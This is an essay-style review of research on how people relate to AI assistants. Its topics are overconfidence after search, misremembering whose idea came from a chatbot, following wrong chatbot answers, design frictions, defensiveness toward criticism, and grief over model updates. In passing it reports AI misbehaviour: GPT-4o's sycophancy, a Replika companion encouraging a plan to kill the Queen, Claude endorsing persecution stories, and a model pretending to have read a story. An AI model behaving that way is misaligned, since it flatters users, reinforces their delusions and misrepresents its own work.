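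The companion account would be undermined if people who call a model a friend stopped missing it as soon as another did the work equally well. According to *AnchoredAI*, earlier research found that people writing with an AI consistently gave it less credit than they gave human collaborators. That would be odd if they thought of the AI as somebody, so there is already a small piece of evidence against applying this account to everyone.

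## Do people check an assistant they experience as their own thinking?

People often accept wrong answers even from a chatbot they have just started using, so users may fail to check an assistant without identifying with it. The main experiments did not measure how participants related to the assistant, so it remains an open question whether identifying with it makes people check even less.

Self-extension could plausibly lead to unchecked errors. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether he can deduct the cost of a home office from his taxes, and it gives him a clear answer. A year later he remembers the rule but not where he got it. He counts it as something he knows about tax, feels more confident about tax in general, and fills in the form without looking anything up. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly one at a time, in different people doing different tasks, and evidence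 that each step happens doesn't show that one leads to the next.

### Mistaking a search for knowledge

The early evidence came from studies of search engines. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on how searching affects people's estimates of their own knowledge. They asked people how well they could explain things like how zips work. Some were told to search the internet to confirm the explanation, and others were told not to. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics, and the searchers gave themselves higher ratings.

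*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, people answered ten general-knowledge questions either alone or with Google, then rated their agreement with statements about themselves, such as "I have a better memory than most people" (an example given by the British Psychological Society). The Google users got more questions right and were also more confident in their own memories. In the second experiment, people who had just used Google expected to do better on another quiz without it than those who had not. The Google users in the first experiment may have been pleased with their scores, but this result makes that less likely to be the whole explanation for their confidence.

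Searching for information, rather than the information itself, seems to inflate people's confidence. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain more highly than people who read the same explanations without searching. This confidence can be misplaced. In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz either by searching online or by reading the same material directly. The searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

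A better-known claim about search engines, that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, has held up less well. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported the effect in 2011, but a large replication project failed to reproduce it in 2018. Researchers in Berlin then tried again with 117 people and a design that took account of Sparrow's comments on the first failure, and reported the result in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*. These failures don't count against Ward's or Fisher's results, which concern what people think of themselves after a search.

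It is less clear why searching has this effect. Flanagin and Lew (2023) found qualified support for the idea that people mistake easy processing for ability. Lew and Flanagin (2024) ask whether the technology causes the confusion or only contributes to it, since people often feel they know something they can't recall. Someone who half-remembers the capital of Mongolia may see it on the screen and conclude that she knew it all along.

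People can mistake other people's knowledge for their own without using a device. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical paper on intellectual humility, cites studies finding that people think they can explain a natural phenomenon better if they hear that experts understand it. Presumably they don't experience those experts as part of their own minds. So a person who counts an assistant's knowledge as her own may be making an ordinary mistake about where knowledge is kept, without experiencing the assistant as part of herself.

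### Forgetting whose idea it was

A search engine shows a list of other people's pages, but an assistant writes sentences that its user can paste into her own work, which should make the source harder to remember. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested this in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) with 184 people, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each person came up with five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They used a chatbot for half the problems and had to paste its text instead of typing their own. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot half the time. About a week later they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

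When people had done everything themselves, they correctly identified the source of the idea an estimated 92.4 per cent of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7 per cent of the time. This is worse than chance, so they were mostly claiming the chatbot's ideas as their own.

But they also credited the chatbot with ideas that were their own. When the idea was theirs and the chatbot had helped write the sentence, they were right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 79.3 per cent when the chatbot had helped with both. All four figures are consistent with participants using the style of a sentence to infer whose idea it was. The test displayed the sentence without the original idea, and 58.2 per cent of participants said they used clues such as writing style. A person who recognised her own style could reasonably infer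 that the idea was hers too. If the idea was in fact the chatbot's, she would have been wrong about its source, but she need not have experienced the chatbot's thinking as her own.

Even so, mistakes about an idea's source could reduce checking. In the two mixed cases, people were about as confident when they were wrong about the source as when they were right, so nothing would have prompted them to look for the mistake. Zindulka and colleagues warn that people may trust a document too much if they misremember the AI's contribution as their own, but they did not test this.

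People seem to know much better how much of the work is their own when asked right after finishing it. Bergh and Vassar gave 55 programming students either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89 per cent against 69) but remembered less about it immediately afterwards (41 per cent against 53). They said that only 45 per cent of the code was their own, compared with 81 per cent in the search group. This fits earlier evidence that people disown what AI writes. They may disown it at first and claim some of it later, once they have forgotten how they produced it, but testing that would require asking the same people twice.

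### Confidence without grounds

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects self-assessment, describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed. People who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after it was gone. Telling them immediately whether they were right reduced the effect but did not remove it.

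This matters for checking because people look things up when they feel they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The experimenters chose questions the AI would almost always get wrong, so the result may not carry over to a mostly reliable assistant. They say future work should measure verification directly.

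There is weak evidence that users become more confident in AI over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and asked how often AI's answers to simple problems were right. The share who said that all of them were right rose from 22.2 to 47.8 per cent. However, only 19 to 32 people answered in each wave, and people may have become more confident because the models got better.

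### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from offloading, which is deliberately handing part of a task to a tool such as a calculator.

They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents but costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, and it sounded confident either way.

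People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half its answers were wrong.

The figure of 79.8 per cent probably makes the chatbot look more influential than it was. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of anyway, and those working alone got only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Many people who followed the chatbot into an error would have made the same error without it. The change in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5 per cent of the puzzles on which it was wrong, about 14 percentage points fewer than people working alone. (They solved 71.0 per cent of those on which it was right.)

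Whether participants followed an answer is also an imperfect measure of whether they checked it. A participant who worked through a puzzle carefully but made a mistake and ended up agreeing with the chatbot would count as having surrendered.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3 per cent against 74.6), so haste is probably not the main reason people follow bad advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among people who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just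 more suspicious.

This is the largest improvement in the three experiments, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback may be hard to provide in ordinary work. Ines, the translator whose assistant turned "ten working days" into "ten days", would need someone to tell her about the error soon after she made it.

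### Is identification to blame?

Participants in these experiments had no history with the chatbot, and it seems unlikely that they came to experience it as part of themselves within seven puzzles. Some may have brought habits from the assistants they use at home. But the simplest reading is that people will follow a machine's wrong answers even when they have no special tie to it.

Trust in AI explains more. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in that experiment. Across all three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

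Treating the assistant as a companion doesn't appear to be the explanation either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which people who thought an AI was intelligent were more likely to take its advice, while those who thought it had emotions were slightly less likely to. These are correlations, but they suggest that people defer to an assistant because they think it is intelligent.

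Shaw and Nave measured trust, intelligence and enjoyment of thinking, but not identification. Godinho and colleagues measured something close to identification but did not test whether people checked ChatGPT's answers. Manoli and colleagues' comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users suggests that a study could separate closeness from trust.

Identification could still have an effect of its own. Trust is a belief about how reliable something is, and evidence of errors can change it. Someone who experiences an assistant's answer as her own thought may never ask how reliable it is. If so, evidence of errors should have less effect on how carefully people check an assistant they identify with than one they merely trust. Researchers could test this by adapting Shaw and Nave's third experiment, first asking regular users how they relate to their own assistants and then giving them puzzles to solve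 with those assistants. Users who identify with an assistant might instead check it more.

A stronger test would randomly vary how much users identify with an assistant, because people who already identify with one probably differ from other users in many ways. Zhang, Villa and El Ali (2026), in *Is it Me?*, describe a virtual-reality prototype that might make this possible. The user speaks through an avatar, and an AI then continues her argument in either a copy of her voice or a robotic one. Zhang and colleagues plan an experiment in which the AI sometimes reverses the user's conclusion, and they intend to ask users whether they feel like the author of what the avatar says. They could also plant factual errors and see whether users catch fewer of them when the AI speaks in a copy of their voice.

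### Should an assistant be easy to forget?

Philosophers have already debated the remedy, before any such test has been run. Much of the debate is about transparency in use, which means that people don't notice a tool while they are using it. Designers usually want this, and some philosophers think a tool has to be transparent to become part of its user's mind.

Michael Wheeler argued in his 2019 article "The Reappearing Tool" that smart tools should make us reconsider the goal of designing tools that users don't notice. A hammer that goes unnoticed does little harm, but a tool that uses artificial intelligence can give its user conclusions that she would have questioned if she had noticed where they came from. In some cases, then, designers should make the tool noticeable again. If a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the user's mind, this change would mean that it no longer is.

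In "Should We Discourage AI Extension?" (2024), Hadeel Naeem and Julian Hauser acknowledge the danger but argue that we can deal with it without giving up transparent use. People are unlikely to use an unreliable tool transparently for long, because its failures will draw their attention to it. Even if a user doesn't notice the tool while working, she can think about its reliability at other times. Naeem and Hauser think she is using it responsibly as long as something makes her notice it when it starts to go wrong.

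Shaw and Nave's results support part of this reply. When people received feedback, they became better at rejecting wrong answers. But in the first experiment, which gave no feedback, people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Nothing had interrupted their use of the assistant, because a wrong answer looked just like a right one. Naeem and Hauser's reply applies to errors that people discover, but it gives little reassurance about Ines's contracts.

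Clark advises people to get better at judging what to trust. This approach relies more on the user, but it keeps good tools easy to use. It also requires people to recognise the situations in which an assistant tends to fail, which are hard to learn from errors that nobody catches. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* leaves open whether teaching people how language models fail would restore their willingness to withhold judgement.

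Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that researchers should treat AI as part of the user's mind, and that safety has to come from the person and the AI regulating each other, not from outside control of either. They want assistants to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. These features would help mainly by reminding the user that the answer came from somewhere else, which is close to what Wheeler wants. The proposal also depends on users who can still judge for themselves, and Gutoreva and colleagues offer no data showing that their approach would produce such users.

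### When a chatbot confirms a delusion

Asking another person is often a good way to check a belief. A long-married couple who reminisce together can correct each other's memories and reassure each other that something really happened. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that a chatbot can seem to offer the same reassurance. It serves both as a tool for thinking and as what Osler calls a "quasi-Other", something its user experiences rather like another person. It may therefore introduce a false belief into the user's thinking, or affirm and elaborate one the user already holds.

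Osler's main example of the second is Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed he was a trained Sith assassin from *Star Wars*. In December 2021 he spent weeks telling Sarai, his Replika companion, about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai told him he was "well trained" and that the plan could work, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. She calls this a distributed delusion, meaning that the chatbot was part of the process that sustained his false beliefs.

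Clinicians had diagnosed Chail with delusions, and we can't tell from the case what he would have done without Sarai. But the case does show that checking can fail in a way the limb comparison doesn't cover. Sarai's agreement could reassure Chail only if it seemed to come from someone else, because people get little reassurance from agreeing with themselves. An assistant can therefore mislead users who see it as separate from themselves, and may mislead them more effectively because they see it that way. Asking Sarai didn't count as checking by the standard used here, because its answers depended on what Chail had told it.

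Anthropic's researchers looked for milder versions of this in about 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of the worst cases, Claude endorsed users' stories of persecution, or wrote personal messages that users apparently sent word for word. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The researchers could not observe what people did after they closed the chat, so we don't know how many checked with someone else. The study also doesn't show whether these users regarded Claude as part of themselves, as a friend or as an authority.

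### What happens when designers add friction

If smooth use is the problem, designers can add friction. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six ways of doing so. Twenty-four people wrote pieces of 50 to 80 words with an ordinary chatbot, with each of the six altered versions, and with no AI. After each piece, they rated their sense of personal ownership of it from 1 to 5. The average with the ordinary chatbot was 2.00.

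| What the altered chatbot did | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|
| Replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Required a prompt of at least 20 words and gave a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Showed its reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| Made the user draft an answer first | 1.04 |
| Showed its reply only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |
| No AI, for comparison | 2.71 |

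These are large increases on a five-point scale, but Chen and Gero did not measure whether people checked more. They also chose topics that needed no outside facts, so there was little to check. The frictions seem to have raised ownership largely because people did more of the writing themselves. One participant, who felt the result was his, said of the version with the 15-second limit, "I just wrote it myself."

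Memory improved in most cases. People recalled 38 per cent of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, about 78 per cent with the version that asked questions, and 88 per cent of what they had written alone. Someone who remembers her own argument is better able to notice a mistake in it, but remembering it isn't evidence that she will look for one.

The frictions slowed writing so much that every altered version took longer on average than writing without AI. People also found ways around them. One person met the minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters. Few users would keep the frictions on for long if they could switch them off.

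Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, used a gentler way to get longer prompts. Their 29 participants could send a short prompt for a story only after holding down a button for up to a minute or moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times. People wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories. In a second experiment with 30 people, suggestions from an AI made the prompts even longer but did not increase ownership further. Again, the researchers did not measure whether people checked the AI's output, and made-up stories contain few facts to check.

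The evidence is better for measures aimed directly at reliance. Chen and Gero cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which features that forced people to think reduced their overreliance on AI recommendations. One feature, as Joshi and Vogel describe it, made people wait before they saw the AI's suggestion. People liked such features less, which may be why ordinary chatbots seldom have them. Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean that people checked the suggestions, because a person can reject one on a hunch.

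For Ines, the most promising friction is probably the one that made users draft an answer first. If she had to translate the deadline herself before seeing the assistant's version, she would have "ten working days" on her screen when the assistant wrote "ten days". But her draft helps only if she compares the two. Drafting first was the only friction that did not reliably improve recall in Chen and Gero's study, where the chatbot followed each user's draft with fairly complete prose that the user could adopt. A tool for translators might therefore do better to highlight every number and date that differs between the two versions, and make her choose between them with the German in front of her.

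## How do people react to criticism of a model they identify with?

If someone told Ines that her assistant often gets deadlines wrong, she would have good reason to check hers. But she would have to believe the criticism first, and if she counts the assistant's abilities as her own, the criticism also reflects badly on her. Psychologists call information that could damage a person's view of herself an identity threat. People may respond by discounting the critic, defending what they criticised, or reasserting their own worth in some other way.

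In experiments on brands, people who identified with a company's products sometimes defended them against criticism and sometimes turned against the company instead. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on AI users, so our conclusions about assistants are mostly inference, with a little evidence from online forums.

### Starbucks, Adidas and self-esteem

*When a Threat to the Brand Is a Threat to the Self* (Lisjak, Lee and Gardner, 2012) reports four studies of people who identified with a brand that was attacked. According to Van Camp's *Love Thyself, Love Thy Brand*, the brands were Facebook and Starbucks, and the attack on Starbucks was a critical editorial. Among people who identified strongly with the brand and had been put on the defensive by the experimenters, opinions of it stayed the same or improved after they read the editorial.

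This reaction depended on implicit self-esteem as well as identification. Implicit self-esteem means people's automatic feelings about themselves, which researchers infer from indirect tests. When the experimenters had people focus on themselves, only those with low implicit self-esteem defended the brand.

The researchers also gave some participants, students at Northwestern University, a chance to feel good about something else. The students rated people at their own university and at another one on qualities such as intelligence. Psychologists call this self-affirmation, or restoring one's sense of worth through something unrelated to the threat. Those who would otherwise have defended Starbucks then gave it less favourable ratings. This is the most informative result of the four studies because the editorial was as convincing as before. If people had defended Starbucks only because they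 found the editorial weak, praising their university should not have changed their minds.

In related experiments published the same year, Shirley Cheng, Tiffany Barnett White and Lan Nguyen Chaplin measured people's self-esteem before and after showing them bad news about a favourite brand. In an example from The Daily Illini's *University researcher explores how connection to brand affects self-esteem* (2011), people with a strong connection to Adidas read that its sponsorship of the Olympics had been a marketing flop. Afterwards they agreed more readily that they were falling short of who they wanted to be. According to White, this did not happen to people who merely liked a brand or used it often, which is a good reason for studies of AI to distinguish identification from affection and heavy use too.

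People who identified with a brand still viewed it favourably after bad news about it, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Research*, so a critic who looked only at their ratings would have missed that the news hurt them. White said that people who could affirm themselves in other ways were "not defensive at all".

*Seeing Brands Through "Me" Colored Glasses* (White, 2017) describes later experiments in which the influence also went from self to brand. Negative feedback about people themselves lowered their trust in the brands they felt connected to. If assistants worked like this, a user who lost confidence in herself would also lose confidence in an assistant she counted as part of herself. Lila, who berated herself over her work emails but admired ChatGPT's versions, showed the opposite pattern.

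### How far to trust the comparison

Other researchers have had mixed results. *The Nature and Effects of Consumer Identity Fusion in Consumer-Brand Relationships* (Lin, 2012), a dissertation, found that people who felt at one with a brand were more likely than others to respond constructively when it let them down. When Lin added self-affirmation, it made them less likely to leave a brand that had wronged them personally. It should have made them more likely to leave if people stand by a brand mainly to protect themselves. Self-affirmation also did not have the expected effect on their opinion of the brand.

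It is also unclear how self-affirmation works. One common method is to have people write about a value that matters to them. *Why does writing about important values reduce defensiveness?* (2008) reports that this made people feel more loving and connected, and that these feelings, rather than any change in how people felt about themselves, completely accounted for the drop in defensiveness. This makes it harder to use self-affirmation to tell the limb account from the companion account, because a user who loves her assistant as a friend might also become less defensive after writing about her values. A compliment on Ines's last contract would be a cleaner test, because it concerns the ability that the criticism questioned.

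Brands and assistants differ most in the consequences of ignoring criticism. A runner can ignore the news about Adidas and the Olympics because it has no bearing on whether her shoes will hold together, but Ines may lose a client if she ignores a true report about deadlines. Still, people sometimes defend themselves against information they badly need. Psychologists have studied this with health warnings, and *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) describes an experiment in which 84 people, some of them coffee drinkers, read about health problems linked to caffeine. So high stakes probably make defensiveness less likely but don't rule it out.

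If Ines did respond defensively, she might not argue with anyone. *The Role of Self-Brand Overlap in Consumer Evaluations* (Hart, 2013) reviews research on how people protect their self-esteem by blaming failures on circumstances, spending less time reading unflattering information about themselves, and remembering their successes better than their failures. Ines could blame a mistranslation on a badly drafted contract, skip an article about the model's faults, and forget most of the errors she had caught. Forgetting the errors would affect her checking most, because she can only learn which numbers to compare with the German if she remembers which ones went wrong.

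### What GPT-4o's defenders were answering

Two surveys come close to testing how AI users react to criticism of a model they identify with. Godinho and colleagues measured something like identification with ChatGPT and asked about its consequences for use, performance and social well-being, but not about reactions to criticism. In Manoli and colleagues' survey, users who felt closer to their chatbot tended to see AI as less of a threat. That could be defensiveness, or these users may have had better experiences with AI.

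The largest collection of posts by GPT-4o's defenders is also of limited use for studying how they react to criticism. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts from the #keep4o campaign to preserve the model, but excluded replies and quote posts, where people usually answer their critics. Wu also recorded why people wanted to keep GPT-4o, but not whether they accepted criticism of it.

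Wu documents some of the criticism. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later said that one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o was a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance." In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." (An aligned model is, roughly, one that behaves as its developers intend.) The post is no longer online.

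An angry reply to these remarks is not necessarily a sign of identity threat. The charge of sycophancy is about the model, and anyone can test it. The remark about reliance is partly about the users, so a user who takes it personally has understood it correctly. Roon's post combines a claim about the model with a wish for its death. Someone could resent the wish because she loves GPT-4o, or because she thinks it is callous toward people who do.

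Some criticism targets users even more directly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who thought GPT-4o had deluded people into believing they were geniuses by treating their trivial ideas as groundbreaking. A person whose idea GPT-4o praised this way has her own reasons to object to that criticism, regardless of how she feels about the model.

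Critics may also challenge the user's connection to the model, for instance by telling her that it is only software and not part of her. This could backfire. *A Unified Theory of Consumer Response to Self-Concept Threat* reports three experiments in which threatening people's association with a brand made them prefer it more.

Some users give clear reasons for defending GPT-4o. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who had asked GPT-4o for critiques of fiction. The user wrote that GPT-4o picked up symbolism and irony without being asked, whereas GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. This user was defending the model they preferred, but the claim is specific, and anyone with a short story could check it.

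Other defenders may accept the criticism but disagree about how much it matters. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often actively sought affirming answers. Someone who knows that a model flatters her and says it helps her anyway isn't denying the criticism. She may be wrong about what is good for her, and she may be ignoring harm to other people. Critics can argue with her about both, but neither is evidence that she feels threatened.

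A double standard would be a better sign of defensiveness. If a user dismisses a test showing that her own model makes things up, but accepts the same test when it finds that flaw in a rival model, she can't be basing her judgment on the quality of the evidence. Single posts rarely show this, because we seldom see the same person judge both results.

### Why close users might complain most

The opposite prediction is also plausible. People who use a model every day have more chances to notice its faults, and they may care more about getting them fixed.

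For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Many of these users had discovered ChatGPT's sycophancy themselves. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, tested it with deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT changed its position when they reworded the question. Users also recommended remedies to one another, such as refining their custom instructions or starting a new chat so that the model had less context.

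These people criticized a tool they used heavily, but neither study measured whether they identified with it. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so they were bound to find many complaints. Users who notice a fault may still misjudge it. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and thought it became too agreeable after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rollback of an April update for being too agreeable.

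Marketing research gives another reason to expect complaints from the most committed users. Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux (2014) studied customers who had complained about a company online. They found that customers with the strongest relationships with the company lost their desire for revenge more slowly than others did, and became more inclined to avoid the company. These customers were also more receptive to an apology or compensation.

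People's reactions seem to depend on the kind of failure. The American Marketing Association's *How Customers Become the Worst Enemies or the Best Friends* (2017) describes research in which a strong relationship with a company softened people's reaction to a faulty product but made them angrier when the company treated them badly. Customers felt most betrayed if the company had led them to expect personal interest and a place in the "family". Those studies concern relationships, so they bear mainly on the companion account. But *The influence of self-brand connection on consumer reactions to symbolic incongruency* (Gürhan Canli and Sayin, 2024) found that people who connected a brand with themselves also reacted worse than others when the brand acted against what it stood for.

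So a user who identifies with an assistant may forgive it for getting a date wrong but be furious to learn that it has been flattering her. If she counted its judgement as part of her own, a report of sycophancy implies that her judgement has been worse than she thought and that its praise of her work meant little. I expect some users to deny such a report and others to become the model's harshest critics, but the brand experiments don't show how many would react each way.

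An AI user can also separate a product from its maker more easily than a Starbucks customer can. She can blame OpenAI for training GPT-4o to flatter users and still defend the model. An observer who counted only her criticism of the company or only her praise of the model would mistake her for a critic or a loyalist.

### An experiment on AI users

To find out whether identification makes people reject true criticism, researchers could recruit regular users of two rival assistants and proceed as follows:

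1. Several weeks beforehand, ask the users whether they count the assistant's abilities and mistakes as their own. Measure attachment, trust and amount of use separately.
2. Find a fault that both assistants really have, such as dropping the word "working" from deadlines. Randomly assign each user to read about this fault in her own assistant or in the rival.
3. Randomly vary the evidence as well, so that some users see a careful test with examples and others see only an unsupported complaint.
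4. Ask how believable the criticism is, and pay users for accurately predicting how often the assistant will make the error in a new set of documents.
5. Give everyone a task with her own assistant that contains several errors of this kind, and record whether she opens the original documents.

The limb account predicts that users who identify strongly with their assistant will believe criticism of their own model less than criticism of the rival, even when the evidence is good. If they reject only the unsupported complaint, they are probably being sensible. Half the users could also receive an honest compliment on work they did without AI. If the limb account is right, this should make the strongly identified users more willing to believe the careful test.

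Randomly assigning the criticism would show its effect, but not the effect of identification. People who identify with an assistant may, for example, know it better than other users and have good reason to doubt a particular criticism. Choosing a fault that few users have heard of would reduce this problem. Researchers would also have to screen many users. If one in twenty identified strongly with an assistant, they would have to screen 8,000 to find 400 who did.

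Recording what users do in the last step is essential because people may not admit that a criticism has affected them. Cheng and colleagues' participants kept praising the brand while feeling worse about themselves. Ines might tell the researchers that the criticism was nonsense, then go back and check every deadline against the German text.

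## How do people react when the model is updated?

Ines can ignore a critic, but she can't ignore an update, because the assistant she opens the next morning behaves differently. Her reaction probably depends on what she thinks has changed. She may feel that a tool works better or worse, that someone she knew has become a stranger, or that she has lost an ability of her own. Only the last would suggest self-extension.

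Users often disagree about what an update has changed. In August 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This was an update to ChatGPT, but it also made GPT-4o unavailable for a time. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments on the switch, quotes a Japanese user who felt they had lost "a friend of my heart" and cried all morning. An English-speaking user complained that GPT-5 struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. The study picked these comments for clarity, so they don't show how common either view was. Researchers have paid much more attention to users who felt they had lost a friend than to those who found the tool less useful.

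### Replika drops erotic role-play

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide. Users who tried to flirt with their companions got the reply "let's change the subject". Moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. Late in March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

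*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Daily posts quadrupled after the update, from 93 to 374. Negative posts had been about as common as positive ones, and became more than twice as common. The researchers found no similar change in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, less than 1 per cent of the total.

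Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 to losing it altogether. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so many users were also reacting as customers who had lost something they paid for, and the same person could feel both rejected and cheated.

A survey of 120 Replika users separates grief from disappointment a little better. De Freitas and colleagues asked them to imagine losing various things for good and to rate their reactions on a 100-point scale. The users expected to be about equally disappointed by losing their Replika or a favourite app (both about 75), but to mourn the Replika more. They would mourn it (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). This looks like attachment, though the participants came from Replika's official forums and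 were probably unusually devoted to it.

### Imagining a colder companion

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps to test whether an update could cause such grief. Some imagined an update that left their companion's behavior unchanged, while others imagined one that made it cold and uninterested in them. When the company offered no way back to the old version, expected mourning averaged 51 after the cold update and 8 after the one that changed nothing.

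De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to perceived identity discontinuity, the belief that the companion is no longer the same one. Participants who held this belief more strongly expected to mourn more and valued the updated app less. The belief accounted for nearly all the extra mourning in the statistical analysis.

This does not show that people grieve because they think the companion has become someone else. The researchers decided who imagined a cold companion but not who thought its identity had changed, and participants answered the questions about identity and grief on the same page. Someone may say "it's not the same any more" simply because she is upset. A cold companion app is also worse at its job, so participants could have been reacting partly to a bad product.

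Another experiment, with 302 users, partly addresses this problem because the imagined updates were improvements. Participants who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding emotional language agreed that it was more capable, but expected to mourn slightly more (21) than those whose companion had not changed (14). Others imagined that the companion could now talk to thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Their expected mourning averaged 40. People can evidently expect to grieve over an update they regard as a technical improvement, but improvement alone had only a small effect.

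None of these studies asked whether users felt less capable or less like themselves after an update, so they could not have detected self-extension.

### The same analysis for ChatGPT

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and his colleagues later compared the Replika update with ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. As Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*, they classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update by tone, main emotion, and explicit mentions of loss or mental health. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20 per cent of those about Replika and 15 per cent of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

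De Freitas points out that the study records what people wrote, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users choose to post and are more likely than most to be heavy users. The percentages describe posts rather than people, so if unhappy users post more and contented ones stay quiet, the share of negative posts can double even if few people change their minds. The size of the rise is uncertain. The 2024 analysis of Replika also found that about 38 per cent of posts were negative after the update, but it put the earlier figure at about 25 per cent instead of 13.

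Negative posts are a poor measure of grief, because people complain about new models for many other reasons. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* found that the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points around the release of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Users were concerned about censorship, access and reliability, none of which involves losing a companion. *Mutual Wanting in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), which analysed comments from before and after GPT-5's release, found only a small drop in average sentiment, from 0.479 to 0.435. Complaints about performance, safety and accuracy became more common.

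### Replaced or silenced?

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community of that name for people in relationships with chatbots, and found that coping with model changes and loss made up 16.73 per cent of the discussion. About a quarter of this was about rupture and grief. Much of the rest was about practical matters, such as how to preserve a companion's personality or pay for the subscription that gave access to the old model. One user had applied for a 13-hour shift to afford it. The researchers could collect only the top-ranked posts, which may favour dramatic stories, and collection ended in the month GPT-5 came out.

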